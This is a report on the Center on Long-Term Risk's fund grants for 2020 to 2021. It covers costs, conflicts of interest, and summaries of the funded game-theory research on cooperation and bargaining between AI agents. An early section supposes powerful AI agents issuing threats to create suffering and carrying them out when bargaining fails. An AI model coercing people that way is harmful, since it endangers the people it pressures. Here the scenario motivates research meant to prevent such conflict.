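# The CLR Fund's grants on suffering risks and cooperative AI, 2020–2021

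## The fund, its managers and the twelve grants

The CLR Fund is a small fund that makes grants to people and projects that aim to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research charity in London, runs it with donors' money. Between January 2020 and December 2021, the fund made the first payment on twelve grants, ten to individuals and two to institutions. Based on the totals listed on CLR's *CLR Fund* page, the grants come to about $885,000, including later renewals. Most of that sum paid for postgraduate study or for research on how AI systems might cooperate or come into conflict. Smaller amounts went to work on wild animal suffering and on models of the human mind, and to three people planning their careers.

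CLR works on what it calls s-risks, or suffering risks, which are risks of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. When a reader asked about its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) confirmed that suffering on this scale would mostly involve artificial sentience, meaning computer systems able to suffer. EAF was a Swiss charity in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. It housed CLR until late 2021 and paid out all the fund's grants in 2020 and 2021.

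### Why conflict between AI systems

The possibility of threats connects research on bargaining between machines to the prevention of suffering. In its plans for 2020, EAF named malevolence, accident and conflict as possible origins of s-risks, and ranked conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected of them. It particularly feared that powerful AI agents, or people assisted by AI, would make strategic threats against altruistic values.

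An AI system that wants a concession from someone who cares about preventing suffering may find it effective to threaten to create suffering. If the other side gives in, the AI has no need to carry out the threat. But bargaining can fail if the other side thinks the threat is a bluff, or if both sides have committed in advance never to yield. The AI may then carry out the threat. EAF pointed to the Cold War as a precedent for this danger and argued that advanced AI could make the damage much worse.

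A funder who accepts this reasoning will want to know how AI systems can make credible commitments and settle disputes without destructive conflict. One proposal is to give an AI system a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that threateners would target instead of what the system's owners care about. Decision theory, the study of which choices are rational, also matters because the answer may depend on whether another agent predicts or mirrors one's choice. So does cooperative AI, the wider field that studies how AI systems can reach good joint outcomes with one another and with people.

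EAF based its ranking of conflict on judgement and gave no probabilities. The ranking had also not led to a ready remedy. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, staff conceded that their best candidate interventions were either indirect, such as doing more research, or not yet robust enough to carry out. This helps explain why the twelve grants funded so much study and theory.

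### From the EAF Fund to the CLR Fund

EAF opened the fund to donors in November 2018 as the EAF Fund. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund* gave a balance of $68,638 and a forecast of $400,000 to $1.5 million in grants during the first year. The managers put four areas in their top tier:

- decision theory and bargaining
- AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and designs that fail safely
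- AI governance
- macrostrategy, the search for considerations that should change long-term priorities

Below these they placed the theory and history of conflict, and moral circle expansion, the effort to secure moral consideration for all sentient beings.

One reader objected to the wording of the mission, which at first equated s-risks with "worst-case risks". Under an explanation of s-risks then in use, a future with 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones would count as an s-risk. The reader thought such a future, with ten billion happy lives for every unhappy one, was "a pretty amazing outcome". The post also favoured alignment approaches whose failures would be comparatively benign, which raised the question of whether the managers regarded human extinction as benign compared with such a future.

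A manager replied that this was a misreading, though not a baseless one. The manager admitted to leaning that way personally and said that Jonas Vollmer, another manager, would judge the populous future vastly better. The manager said such personal views would not affect grants, because the managers wanted to avoid anything weakly good on some plausible moral views and very bad on others. The managers also changed the fund's mission to reducing "the worst s-risks" from advanced AI. The answer limited what the fund would do but did not resolve the moral disagreement. A further reply from the fund's side allowed that shifting some probability from s-risks towards extinction could be justified, but only for futures that are uncontroversially terrible or that hold most of the suffering at stake.

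CLR later settled on the phrase "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to the expected future suffering that people can influence. Another reader worked out that, on one reading, a terrible event that is almost certain to happen would then not count as an s-risk. The expected future suffering, X, already includes nearly all the suffering the event would cause, so its occurrence would barely push the total above X. This can be fixed by comparing the world with the event to the world without it, and measuring that difference against X. But then an event can stop being an s-risk merely because people come to expect an unrelated, larger catastrophe, which raises X.

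The fund paid out $217,306 in 2019, its first full year, about half the lower figure in the forecast. In its review of that year, EAF counted six grants worth $221,306, which included a $4,000 instalment that the fund paid in July 2020. About $600,000 remained in the account, in part because EAF had failed to hire an analyst to help with grantmaking. EAF advised donors interested in the fund to support EAF itself instead, because the fund could use little more money.

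On 6 March 2020, EAF's research arm, the Foundational Research Institute, became the Center on Long-Term Risk, and EAF remained only as the name of the legal entities. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that staff had found academics tend to associate the word "suffering" with direct charity or activism, so they left it out of the name and used it in the tagline and mission statement instead.

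### How the managers made a grant

A grant needed the approval of a simple majority of the fund managers. Charities, academic institutions and individuals could receive money, but CLR and its affiliated projects could not. The managers had said at the launch that no senior academics were in a position to judge a proposal by its expected effect on s-risks. They consulted specialists on particular points but decided for themselves whether a project mattered.

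Brian Tomasik, Lukas Gloor and Vollmer voted on the fund's grants in 2020. Tomasik had written at length about ethics and the long-term future from a suffering-focused perspective, and had helped found the Foundational Research Institute. Gloor had helped coin the term s-risk. Vollmer had been co-executive director of EAF when the fund began. He left CLR in June 2020 but kept deciding grants into 2021, and CLR names only Tomasik and Vollmer on two of that year's grants. During 2021 Emery Cooper replaced Gloor, Stefan Torges replaced Vollmer, Tobias Baumann replaced Tomasik, and Chi Nguyen also became a manager.

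Applicants could reach the managers through an open round, as in 2019, or through personal contact. In its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) judged open rounds "not to be very valuable so far" and announced a turn to proactive grants, made after investigating a field. It gave no figures to support this judgement. CLR's new summer research fellowship, which drew 67 applications in 2020, led directly to at least two grants, and by the end of 2021 CLR expected to use the fund mostly to support individuals in its own community. Managers can judge people they already know with less effort and more confidence, but if they rely on those people they are less likely to find good researchers whom nobody at CLR has met. Some of the twelve grants went to former staff.

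### The twelve grants

The table gives each grant in the order of its first payment, with the category that CLR assigned to it.

| Recipient | Listed total (US$) | Payment dates | Purpose | CLR's category |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Kaj Sotala | 50,083.00 | 13 January 2020 | Research on multi-agent models of mind | Research |
| Johannes Treutlein | 144,579.10 | 29 June and 5 November 2020; 24 March 2022 | Master's degree in computer science | Study |
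| Rory Svarc | 28,528.00 | 7 August 2020 | Master's degree in economics | Study |
| Animal Ethics | 47,409.00 | 7 August 2020 | Bringing wild animal suffering into academia and animal advocacy | Research |
| Anthony DiGiovanni | 83,342.53 | 20 August 2020; 5 January and 3 September 2021 | Doctoral study in statistics | Study |
| Nisan Stiennon | 81,000.00 | 28 May 2021 | Research on what it means for agents to cooperate | Research |
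| Timothy Chan | 6,393.30 | 22 July 2021 | Four-month stay in Beijing | Career support |
| Samuel Martin | 78,165.47 | 22 July and 18 November 2021; 9 May 2022 | Research linking multi-agent AI safety to catastrophe scenarios | Research |
| Anonymous | 7,200.00 | 12 August 2021 | Time for career reflection | Career support |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 100,000.00 | 25 August 2021 | Doctoral study in computer science | Study |
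| University of Michigan | 251,060.00 | 14 October 2021 | Game-theoretic research on bargaining agents under Michael Wellman | Research |
| Winston Oswald-Drummond | 7,000.00 | 23 December 2021 | College consultant for a university transfer | Career support |
| Total | 884,760.40 | | | |

By these categories, research received 57% of the money, study 40% and career support 2%. The categories are loose, since the Animal Ethics grant counts as research but also paid for outreach. The only two institutions funded, the University of Michigan and Animal Ethics, received a third of the total, with 28% going to Michigan.

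The total is higher than what the fund spent on these grants in 2020 and 2021. The fund made Treutlein's last payment, worth about $24,800, in March 2022, and paid Martin's last £24,000 in May 2022. Oesterheld's grant began as $50,000 and doubled with an extension that CLR does not date separately. The fund therefore spent between about $780,000 and $830,000 on the twelve grants in those two years. It also made two small payments on grants from 2019: the $4,000 instalment of July 2020 for a team modelling cooperation in technology races, and $1,941.20 in July 2021 for survey work by Tobias Pulver, a master's student.

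CLR's annual reviews list only nine of the twelve grants. The 2020 review describes the grants to Treutlein, Svarc and DiGiovanni as helping junior researchers build skills. It mentions Sotala only among grantees who had published, and doesn't mention Animal Ethics. The 2021 list omits the grant to Oswald-Drummond, which was paid on 23 December.

The date Baumann joined is harder to establish. According to the review of 2021, Baumann replaced Tomasik during that year. The grants page lists Baumann as a manager for Oesterheld's grant in August 2021 and Martin's renewal in November, but it still lists Tomasik for the Michigan grant in October and the Oswald-Drummond grant in December. The page gives payment dates, and the managers may have voted some time earlier. Oesterheld's entry also combines the original grant with its extension, so the managers listed may be those who approved the extension.

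### The fund beside larger funders

The fund paid out about $286,000 in 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the same movement, spent $1.4 million that year, nearly five times as much. According to its *May 2021* (2021) report, it then committed $1,650,795 to 27 grants in a single round. The twelve CLR Fund grants total little more than half that amount.

CLR also had influence over money that was not its own. In 2020 some of its staff began to advise the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a new foundation in Basel. CLR's *Fundraiser 2020* (2020) put CERR's funds at about $45 million, all for work to reduce s-risks. Partly on the advice of CLR staff, CERR committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in that field. The Cooperative AI Foundation says the announcement came in a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021.

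CERR also gave $3 million for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who also works on ethics, leads the lab. The lab studies how to make AI systems cooperate with each other and with humans, according to the university's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*. The new Cooperative AI Foundation added $500,000, which it described in its *Announcements* as its first major grant.

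CERR's two commitments total $18 million, about twenty times the sum of the twelve grants. CLR can claim only part of the credit for them, since its role was to advise CERR, which made the decisions. CLR was content with the size and rigour of its recommendations but regretted that it had usually investigated opportunities it heard about through its existing network, and had made no progress on a systematic search. CERR is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry.

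The CLR Fund stayed small even though it had money for more grants. Its balance was $576,879 on 30 November 2020, about $23,000 less than a year earlier. By early December 2021 it held 597,000 Swiss francs (about $650,000), including donations still on their way from partner organisations. Between those two dates it had paid out at least $490,000, so donations and investment gains must have more than replaced what it spent. (CLR invests money it does not expect to use soon in the global stock market.) At the end of each year the fund held more than it had granted in the preceding twelve months, which suggests that its managers lacked grants they thought worth making, or the time to find them.

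### The fund since 2021

CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021 and EAF ceased operations in 2025, according to CLR's *Transparency* page, but the fund has continued. By late 2026 CLR listed 46 grants since 2018, 26 of them made after the twelve. Most of these later grants are smaller. CLR's *Budget* for 2023 set aside £150,000 for the fund's grants, but the five listed for that year total roughly £80,000. The three most recent grants were $1,300 in October 2025, $5,000 in February 2026 and £1,200 in March 2026. CLR still takes applications on a rolling basis, but in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* it asked donors for $400,000 to pay for new staff and computing, with no money for grants.

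Three managers decide grants today, but it is unclear whether the third is Torges or Tristan Cook, CLR's managing director since 2025. CLR names Baumann, Cooper and Torges on the March 2026 grant. A copy of the fund's page on Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, names Cook instead of Torges. Cook may have replaced Torges without CLR updating the names in its grant list, but CLR has not published a date for such a change.

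### Credited outputs

CLR has published its reasons for each of the twelve grants, but not for the 26 that followed. The results are harder to trace, because most recipients were students or independent researchers who would have written something anyway. A later paper is not necessarily a product of the fund, even if a scholarship freed fifteen hours of the writer's week. A publication is a credited output here only if CLR's reports or the publication's own acknowledgements tie it to a grant. Everything else a grantee wrote counts as other work, however close the subject. Even a credited output might have appeared without the grant, so the credit shows only that the grant contributed.

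CLR's lists do not always make clear which publications came from the grants. For 2021, it listed publications directly beside the grants to Martin and Stiennon, but it also kept a joint list for grantees and summer fellows. That list includes DiGiovanni, who had been both a grantee and a summer fellow.

CLR has done little to measure results itself. In its review of 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk said that it did not conduct "any systematic evaluation of our research", especially by external peers. It had meant to begin that year but lacked the capacity, and it also thought evaluation was difficult because its priorities are so unusual. This was about CLR's in-house research. The same review said that the fund's grants, as far as anyone could yet tell, seemed to have led to some meaningful publications and activities. When the fund launched in 2018, its managers planned to experiment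 with ways of evaluating past grants, perhaps by making predictions and checking them, but their published reasons for the twelve grants do not include probabilities for any outcomes.

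## Scholarships and career stipends

Seven of the twelve grants, totaling about $377,000, paid for individuals' time. Four were scholarships for graduate students and three were small career stipends. The students had research plans, but the managers justified the scholarships mostly by the students' ability, commitment to reducing suffering, and prospects of doing useful work years later. Such a grant can fail even if the student does well, because the student might have found the time without it or might go on to a good career that has little to do with s-risks.

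### The price of an hour

Anthony DiGiovanni was a second-year doctoral student in statistics at the University of Michigan when the fund first supported him in August 2020. The first payment, $36,080.69, covered one semester's tuition and a stipend of $2,700 a month for four months. Without it, he would have had to work as a teaching assistant for an introductory class. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, he estimated that the grant would free about 15 hours a week for 15 weeks.

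That makes 225 hours, so the whole payment comes to about $160 an hour and the stipend alone ($10,800) to $48. The higher figure is the relevant one for the fund, since it had to pay the tuition to get the hours. $160 is a lot for an hour of a second-year student's time. But the managers also hoped to help DiGiovanni's career, since they thought the teaching job would be much worse for it, and his supervisor agreed.

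The fund renewed the grant with $36,080.69 in January 2021 and $11,181.15 that September. The September payment was only $381.15 more than four monthly stipends, so it included almost no tuition if the stipend stayed the same. If each semester freed 225 hours, the three semesters cost an average of about $123 per hour freed.

Rory Svarc's grant of $28,528 appears to have cost far less per hour of time freed. Svarc was in the second year of a master's degree in economics at Birkbeck College, University of London, and could not take out a student loan because this was his second graduate degree. Without the grant, he would have needed a full-time job to pay his remaining fees and living costs in London. He estimated that the money would free about 45 hours a week. CLR does not give the number of weeks, but the grant would come to about $21 per hour freed over 30 weeks, or $12 over a full year.

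The managers thought Svarc might well save fewer hours than that, but still judged the grant worth making. They knew him from two application processes and wanted him to have time to build skills for later research on s-risks. He became a CLR summer research fellow in 2021, according to CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. So he stayed in touch with the field for at least a year, but CLR's reports do not link any publication to the grant.

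### Two larger scholarships

Johannes Treutlein's grant paid for a master's degree in computer science at the University of Toronto. The first of its three payments, in June 2020, was 129,784 Canadian dollars (US$95,596). Of this, C$54,474 was for tuition and C$75,310 was for living costs and ways to save time, such as renting a flat near the university. COVID-19 delayed the degree by several months, and in November 2020 the fund added €20,405 (US$24,186) for living and research expenses until the degree began. The original allowance covered only 17 months. When Treutlein extended the degree to two years, as many students on the programme do, the fund paid C$30,010 in March 2022 for the remaining seven months.

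The managers described this as an investment in a career in technical AI safety. They cited Treutlein's grades, his offers from several competitive master's and doctoral programmes, and a decision theory paper he had written with the philosopher William MacAskill and others. They also admired him for leaving a successful career in music for a riskier one in mathematics and machine learning, mainly to do good.

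Yet Treutlein did not intend to focus his research mainly on s-risks, and the managers hoped only that he would occasionally contribute to their priorities. His chosen subject, multi-agent reinforcement learning, overlapped with those priorities, and he had based his plans on the part of CLR's research agenda that deals with it. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment.

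Caspar Oesterheld was much more closely connected to those priorities. He was a fourth-year doctoral student in computer science at Duke University when the fund gave him the first half of his $100,000. The managers expected the money to give him more time for research and let him visit important collaborators more often. They thought this especially valuable because he was likely to move to the new cooperative AI lab at Carnegie Mellon, whose focus matched his own.

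The three career stipends went to people earlier in their careers, and CLR has published only a few sentences about each. Timothy Chan received £4,500 ($6,393.30) to move from Hong Kong to Beijing for four months and work on his own projects alongside people interested in global priorities. Winston Oswald-Drummond received $7,000 for a college consultant to help him for six months with applications to transfer to a top university. An anonymous recipient received $7,200 for time to work out their next career steps. The managers relied on each recipient's serious commitment to CLR's mission or to reducing s-risks, and named no research that the money should produce. CLR lists later grants by name only for Chan, who received $85,144.40 in 2022 for a master's degree in computer science and £9,000 in 2024 for a joint research project.

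### Treutlein on coordination between strangers

Treutlein's main paper from this period is about zero-shot coordination, in which agents must cooperate without having trained together. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they earn 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, they earn nothing.

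Agents that train together will settle on one of the nine better levers. But two agents from separate training runs may have settled on different levers, and they will match only about one time in nine. They would do better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

Agents trained with an earlier method, other-play, find this lever. The method trains them to do well even when equivalent options are randomly relabelled, so they gain nothing from privately agreeing on, say, the third lever. Its inventors had argued informally that other-play was optimal for players who share a learning algorithm but have no common labels. Treutlein and colleagues defined this setting precisely and found a counterexample to the claim.

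Their game has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the two players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. They can only guess in the first round, but afterwards each sees what the other pulled. If they matched, they can match again by both repeating or both switching. These two plans score equally under other-play, so separate training runs may learn different ones. Two players with the same plan earn 0.5 on average over the game, while a repeater and a switcher average −0.5 because they fail in the second round whenever they matched in the first.

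The remedy is a shared rule for breaking ties. Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play with such a rule is optimal for the formal problem, and in two toy games it scored close to the best possible. But they also took this result as evidence that the formal problem was flawed, because their tie-breaking rule was a randomly initialised neural network that all players shared, and zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without such arbitrary conventions. They suggested that players should be able to agree on high-level ideas but not on code or random seeds, and acknowledged that they could not yet state this distinction formally.

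The paper narrowly fails the test for a credited output because its link to the fund is doubtful. The acknowledgements credit CLR, Open Philanthropy and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, but do not mention the fund or a grant. The scholarship is a plausible reason for thanking CLR, but Treutlein did part of the work as an intern at the University of California, Berkeley, and a version of the paper served as a bachelor's thesis in Berlin. A 2021 workshop paper on disagreements about fairness between AI systems, which Treutlein wrote with CLR researchers and CLR listed among its staff publications, also narrowly fails the test.

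### DiGiovanni on exploitation

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) examines how an agent can adapt to many kinds of opponent without encouraging them to exploit it. Its example is the game of Chicken, in which each player either yields or insists. If both yield, each earns 0.5. If only one insists, that player earns 1 and the other 0.25. If both insist, they earn nothing.

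If one player always looks for the best reply to what the other does, the other can insist in every round. The adaptive player then learns that 0.25 is better than nothing and yields forever, although taking turns would have given each player 0.625.

DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), tries a sequence of strategies, each with a target reward, and moves on when its average reward falls clearly short of the target. It can learn a best reply, demand the most an opponent can be made to accept, offer a fair split and punish departures from it, or fall back on the most it can guarantee itself. As a safeguard, if its best reply still earns less than a fair share, LAFF stops adapting and enforces the fair split.

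The main theorem is about regret, the amount by which a player's earnings fall short of a benchmark suited to the opponent. Over *T* rounds, LAFF's regret grows roughly as *T*^(2/3), so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. With high probability, this holds against opponents with fixed rules, opponents that learn to follow, and unpredictable opponents, with some exclusions. If the fair split is enforceable, a player who tries to exploit LAFF has regret that grows in proportion to *T*, which makes exploitation a poor strategy in the long run.

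The experimental results were more mixed. In a tournament of eight algorithms over 11 games, two users who both chose LAFF would have had no reason to switch. But a bully paired with a compliant learner was also stable, and LAFF itself bullies opponents that accept anything. In three games, its regret grew in proportion to time against some opponents. DiGiovanni and Tewari also warned that a fixed standard of fairness might stop LAFF from cooperating with an agent that follows a different but reasonable one. This is probably the most important limitation for a funder worried about failed bargains.

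In the paper's acknowledgements, DiGiovanni thanks the "Center on Long-Term Risk Fund" for a grant, which makes the paper the clearest credited output of the four scholarships. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence published the final version in August 2022.

CLR also lists DiGiovanni's 2021 critique of the claim that reducing the risk of human extinction has positive expected value. The managers had hoped for this kind of work and had named research on s-risk strategy as one use of the freed time. But CLR lists work by grantees and summer fellows together, so the list does not show which programme paid for the critique.

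### Oesterheld on similarity

Oesterheld and Treutlein later worked together on a different way for AI systems to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Earlier theorists had shown that programs can cooperate if they can read each other's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) showed that programs can also cooperate if they see only a single number indicating how different they are.

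Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each player submits a program with a threshold. The measured difference between the programs is the gap between their thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and a program cooperates if this difference is no greater than its threshold. If both players choose a threshold of 1, their programs always cooperate.

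Suppose one player lowers their threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap between the programs is now 0.1, so this player's program defects 20% of the time, which gains the player 0.2 on average. But the other program also responds to the gap and defects 10% of the time, which costs the first player 0.3. The first player loses money overall, and the original thresholds form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing only their own choice.

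The general theorem is that, with a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. The researchers also trained neural networks on a more complex version of the dilemma, in which full cooperation scores −1 and full defection −5. In 26 runs of ordinary training, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. When the networks first practised cooperating with copies of themselves and defecting against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average score was about −2.77. The method is promising but not reliable, because the networks quickly unlearned some of the cooperation they had practised.

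This paper does not credit the fund. It thanks CLR for computing power but names other sources of money, including doctoral fellowships from the Future of Life Institute for both Oesterheld and Treutlein. Three other papers Oesterheld worked on also leave the fund out of their acknowledgements: *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022), *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) and *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025). The same fellowship supported his work on the last two. The fund's $100,000 may still have paid for time or travel that helped, but it is harder to say how much the grant added because another funder supported the same doctorate.

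Oesterheld's best-known contribution to CLR's priorities, work on safe Pareto improvements, came before the grant. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves no player worse off, however they would have played the original. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer presented their first paper on the idea at a workshop in 2020. Some of its concepts date from Oesterheld's time at the Foundational Research Institute, CLR's predecessor, according to CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*.

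The work continued in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), which describes a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 9 in a crash. Through binding commitments and side payments, the drivers can replace this game with one that has the same strategic structure, but in which each loses only 2 in a crash. No other outcome gets worse for either driver, and they don't have to agree on who would have swerved.

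Oesterheld moved to Carnegie Mellon, as expected. He was there by July 2023, when he published *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* with Demski and Conitzer, and was still there in November 2026. Treutlein went on to doctoral study. In 2025, DiGiovanni published a paper on safe Pareto improvements with Jesse Clifton, who had led CLR's research on the causes of conflict, and Nicolas Macé, a former CLR fellow. These careers give some support to the fund's bet on people, though it cannot take credit for the later papers.

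### Grants to former colleagues

Treutlein and Oesterheld, who had both worked for CLR or its predecessor, received 69% of the scholarship money. They and Kaj Sotala, another former staff member, received about $295,000, a third of the total for all twelve grants.

CLR acknowledged the conflict of interest in its report on Treutlein's grant. Two of the three managers had worked with Treutlein and were highly confident in their assessment, and the third was also in favour. They had considered the conflict and felt "sufficiently confident in our assessment to make this grant in this particular case". They added that grants within their network were particularly cost-effective to make, and that they were spending time getting to know other candidates. CLR had used almost the same words in 2019 about Tobias Pulver, also a former staff member, so Treutlein's case was less exceptional than the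 wording suggests.

The defence answers a charge of concealment and shows that the managers had good information, but not that they were impartial. Their confidence came from the same acquaintance that created the conflict. The third manager's support is some reassurance, but the fund decides by simple majority, so the two former colleagues could have approved the grant without it. The point about cost-effectiveness does little to establish whether a stranger would have been a better choice.

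Offers from several universities, and later fellowships from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, were independent evidence of Treutlein's ability. An outside reviewer would have been most useful on other questions, such as whether the amount was right, whether someone else would have paid, and whether the fund's largest scholarship should go to a person who did not plan to focus on s-risks. Recusal would have been awkward because it would have left one manager to decide alone.

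The fund could get outside advice on applications, as it did in 2019 when a team asked for $75,000 to model cooperation in technology races. The managers consulted internal and external advisers, one of whom examined the project in detail and came to a tentatively negative view. The managers granted $20,000. CLR mentions no such review for Treutlein.

The fund published even less about the other two. It disclosed Sotala's past employment and explained why a grant suited his separate line of research better than a job, but did not discuss a conflict of interest. Its report on Oesterheld's grant does not mention his earlier work for CLR's predecessor.

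## Research grants on cooperation and conflict between agents

Three of the twelve grants, totaling about $410,000 or nearly half the money awarded, funded research projects on how agents cooperate or come into conflict. Each project had a stated question, so it is easier to compare the research produced with what the managers funded than it is for the scholarships.

### Stiennon on what cooperation means

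In May 2021 the fund gave Nisan Stiennon $81,000 for a year of research on what it means for two agents to cooperate. Without the grant, he would have had to work in industry. CLR wants AI developers to build agents that try to cooperate and reliably succeed when the other agent is also trying. But "trying to cooperate" is hard to define. Two agents may both want a deal and still fail to reach one because each insists on different terms. Stiennon proposed to make the idea precise by proving theorems about programs that can read each other's code.

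The managers knew much less about Stiennon than about the former colleagues they had funded. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, they relied on his CV, one reference and a conversation with a CLR staff member. They thought he had a good enough chance of making progress, though they were unsure whether his exact methods were ideal.

Stiennon credits a CLR grant in *My take on higher-order game theory*, a post from 30 November 2021. Higher-order game theory is the study of agents that reason about how other agents reason. In the game of Chicken, a zeroth-order agent predicts nothing and swerves, because swerving has the least bad worst case. A first-order agent predicts what the other driver will do and chooses the best reply. A second-order agent knows that it faces a first-order agent, so it resolves to go straight and expects the other to foresee this and swerve. Beyond the second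 order, the game becomes a race to commit first.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, higher-order reasoning can lead to cooperation, but not necessarily on equal terms. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A third-order agent commits to cooperate with probability 0.51*q* when its opponent cooperates with probability *q*.

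With these payoffs, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and adds 2 to the other player's payoff. So the opponent loses *q* by cooperating and gains 2 × 0.51*q*, or 1.02*q*, from the cooperation it gets in return. Its expected payoff is 1 + 0.02*q*, which is highest when it always cooperates. It then gets 1.02, while the agent that made the commitment gets 2.49. Mutual cooperation would have given them 2 each.

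The result is Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither player can do better without the other doing worse, but the agent that made the commitment takes about 99% of the gain over mutual defection. If both agents make the same commitment, each must cooperate with a probability equal to 51% of the other's. Only zero satisfies both conditions, so both agents defect and earn 1, a small version of the failed bargain that CLR fears.

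Stiennon also sketched a general theory. In it, a zeroth-order agent is an action, and an agent of any higher order is a rule that takes beliefs about the opponent and returns an agent one order lower, possibly at random. To predict how two agents of the same order will play, one looks for beliefs that match how both agents respond to those beliefs, then repeats this one order down until only actions remain. Two first-order agents that choose best replies reach a Nash equilibrium this way.

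He hoped to get further with second-order agents, and promised a future post about one that would play the best response to any first-order agent and reach a Pareto-optimal result against a copy of itself. That post would have come closest to answering the question the managers had funded, because such an agent could look after its own interests and still cooperate with agents like it.

Stiennon acknowledged that his post added no big ideas to an earlier one by a writer called Diffractor, and that its mathematics was unfinished. He had not settled how to represent probabilities so that consistent beliefs always exist, or whether higher-order agents could compute those beliefs. A reader who had run into the same obstacle suggested some repairs in the comments.

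The sequel does not seem to have appeared. By May 2025, the account Nisan on the forum LessWrong, where Stiennon had published the post, listed three later posts, on an AI start-up, Newton's law of cooling and a US government memorandum on AI. CLR's review of 2021 lists no other publication from the grant, though the funded year still had several months left. Theoretical research often fails, and the managers had funded a year of work without requiring a result, but the only credited output is a five-minute read that leaves the central definition open.

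### Wellman's group on bargaining by simulation

The largest of the twelve grants went to the University of Michigan in October 2021. It provided $251,060 over two years for research under Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who leads the university's Strategic Reasoning Group. The money was for some of Wellman's time, a graduate student, part of a senior research scientist's time, and expenses such as travel and computing. Wellman planned to extend a method called empirical game-theoretic analysis and use it to design and evaluate bargaining agents.

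The method is for games that are too complicated to solve directly but can be simulated on a computer. A negotiation with several rounds of offers has too many possible strategies to list, so the analyst starts with a few. A simulator plays each pairing of these strategies many times, and the average results go into a table of estimated payoffs. The table is small enough for a standard program to find a Nash equilibrium.

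Next, the analyst uses machine learning to train a new strategy that does as well as possible against opponents playing that equilibrium. If the new strategy does better than the existing ones, the analyst adds it to the table, simulates the missing pairings and finds a new equilibrium. The analyst stops when training no longer produces a worthwhile improvement.

Simulating every combination of strategies takes a lot of computation. In a symmetric two-player game, where both players have the same options and payoffs, five strategies produce 15 pairings, including each strategy against itself. A sixth strategy adds six more. With more players, the number grows much faster. Wang and Wellman's *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) includes a test on three-player poker in which 50 rounds of adding strategies produced 125,000 possible combinations.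 Estimating the payoffs of a single combination took 1,000 samples. A search method that skips less useful combinations reduced the number evaluated by only about 10%, to 112,290.

The managers hoped that publications from the grant might draw the attention of researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning to bargaining problems, and that other researchers might use the group's training environments and algorithms to work on solutions. The managers also trusted Wellman's motives. He was affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and had presented at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another group concerned with AI risk.

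The managers disagreed "about the ultimate merit of this line of research" before concluding that it was a bet worth taking. CLR has not published the arguments on either side. One obvious reason for doubt is that better methods for computing how agents will bargain may not make them bargain peacefully, and could also be used to train an agent to drive a hard bargain.

At least two of the group's papers acknowledge a grant from the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), along with support from the US National Science Foundation. EAF paid out the fund's grants, and the fund lists only one grant to Michigan, so it is fairly clear that this is the grant the papers acknowledge.

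The earlier paper, *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2023), improves the way analysts estimate payoffs by replacing the usual table with a tree that records some of the chance events and moves during play. In its example, ten simulations of a pair of strategies give the first player an average payoff of 95.9. A chance event has outcome A in six of these games, where the player's payoff averages 97.5, and outcome B in the other four, where it averages 93.5.

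Suppose the analyst has also simulated ten games with the same opening move but a different strategy for the second player, and outcome A occurs in five of them. These games also provide evidence of how likely A is, so the analyst can pool all twenty and estimate its probability at 55%. The payoff estimate for the original pair becomes 0.55 × 97.5 + 0.45 × 93.5, or 95.7. In general, if four strategy combinations share the start of a path through the tree, the guaranteed limit on the estimation error is half as large as with a table. The tree also gave more accurate estimates in experiments on three invented games, none of which was about bargaining.

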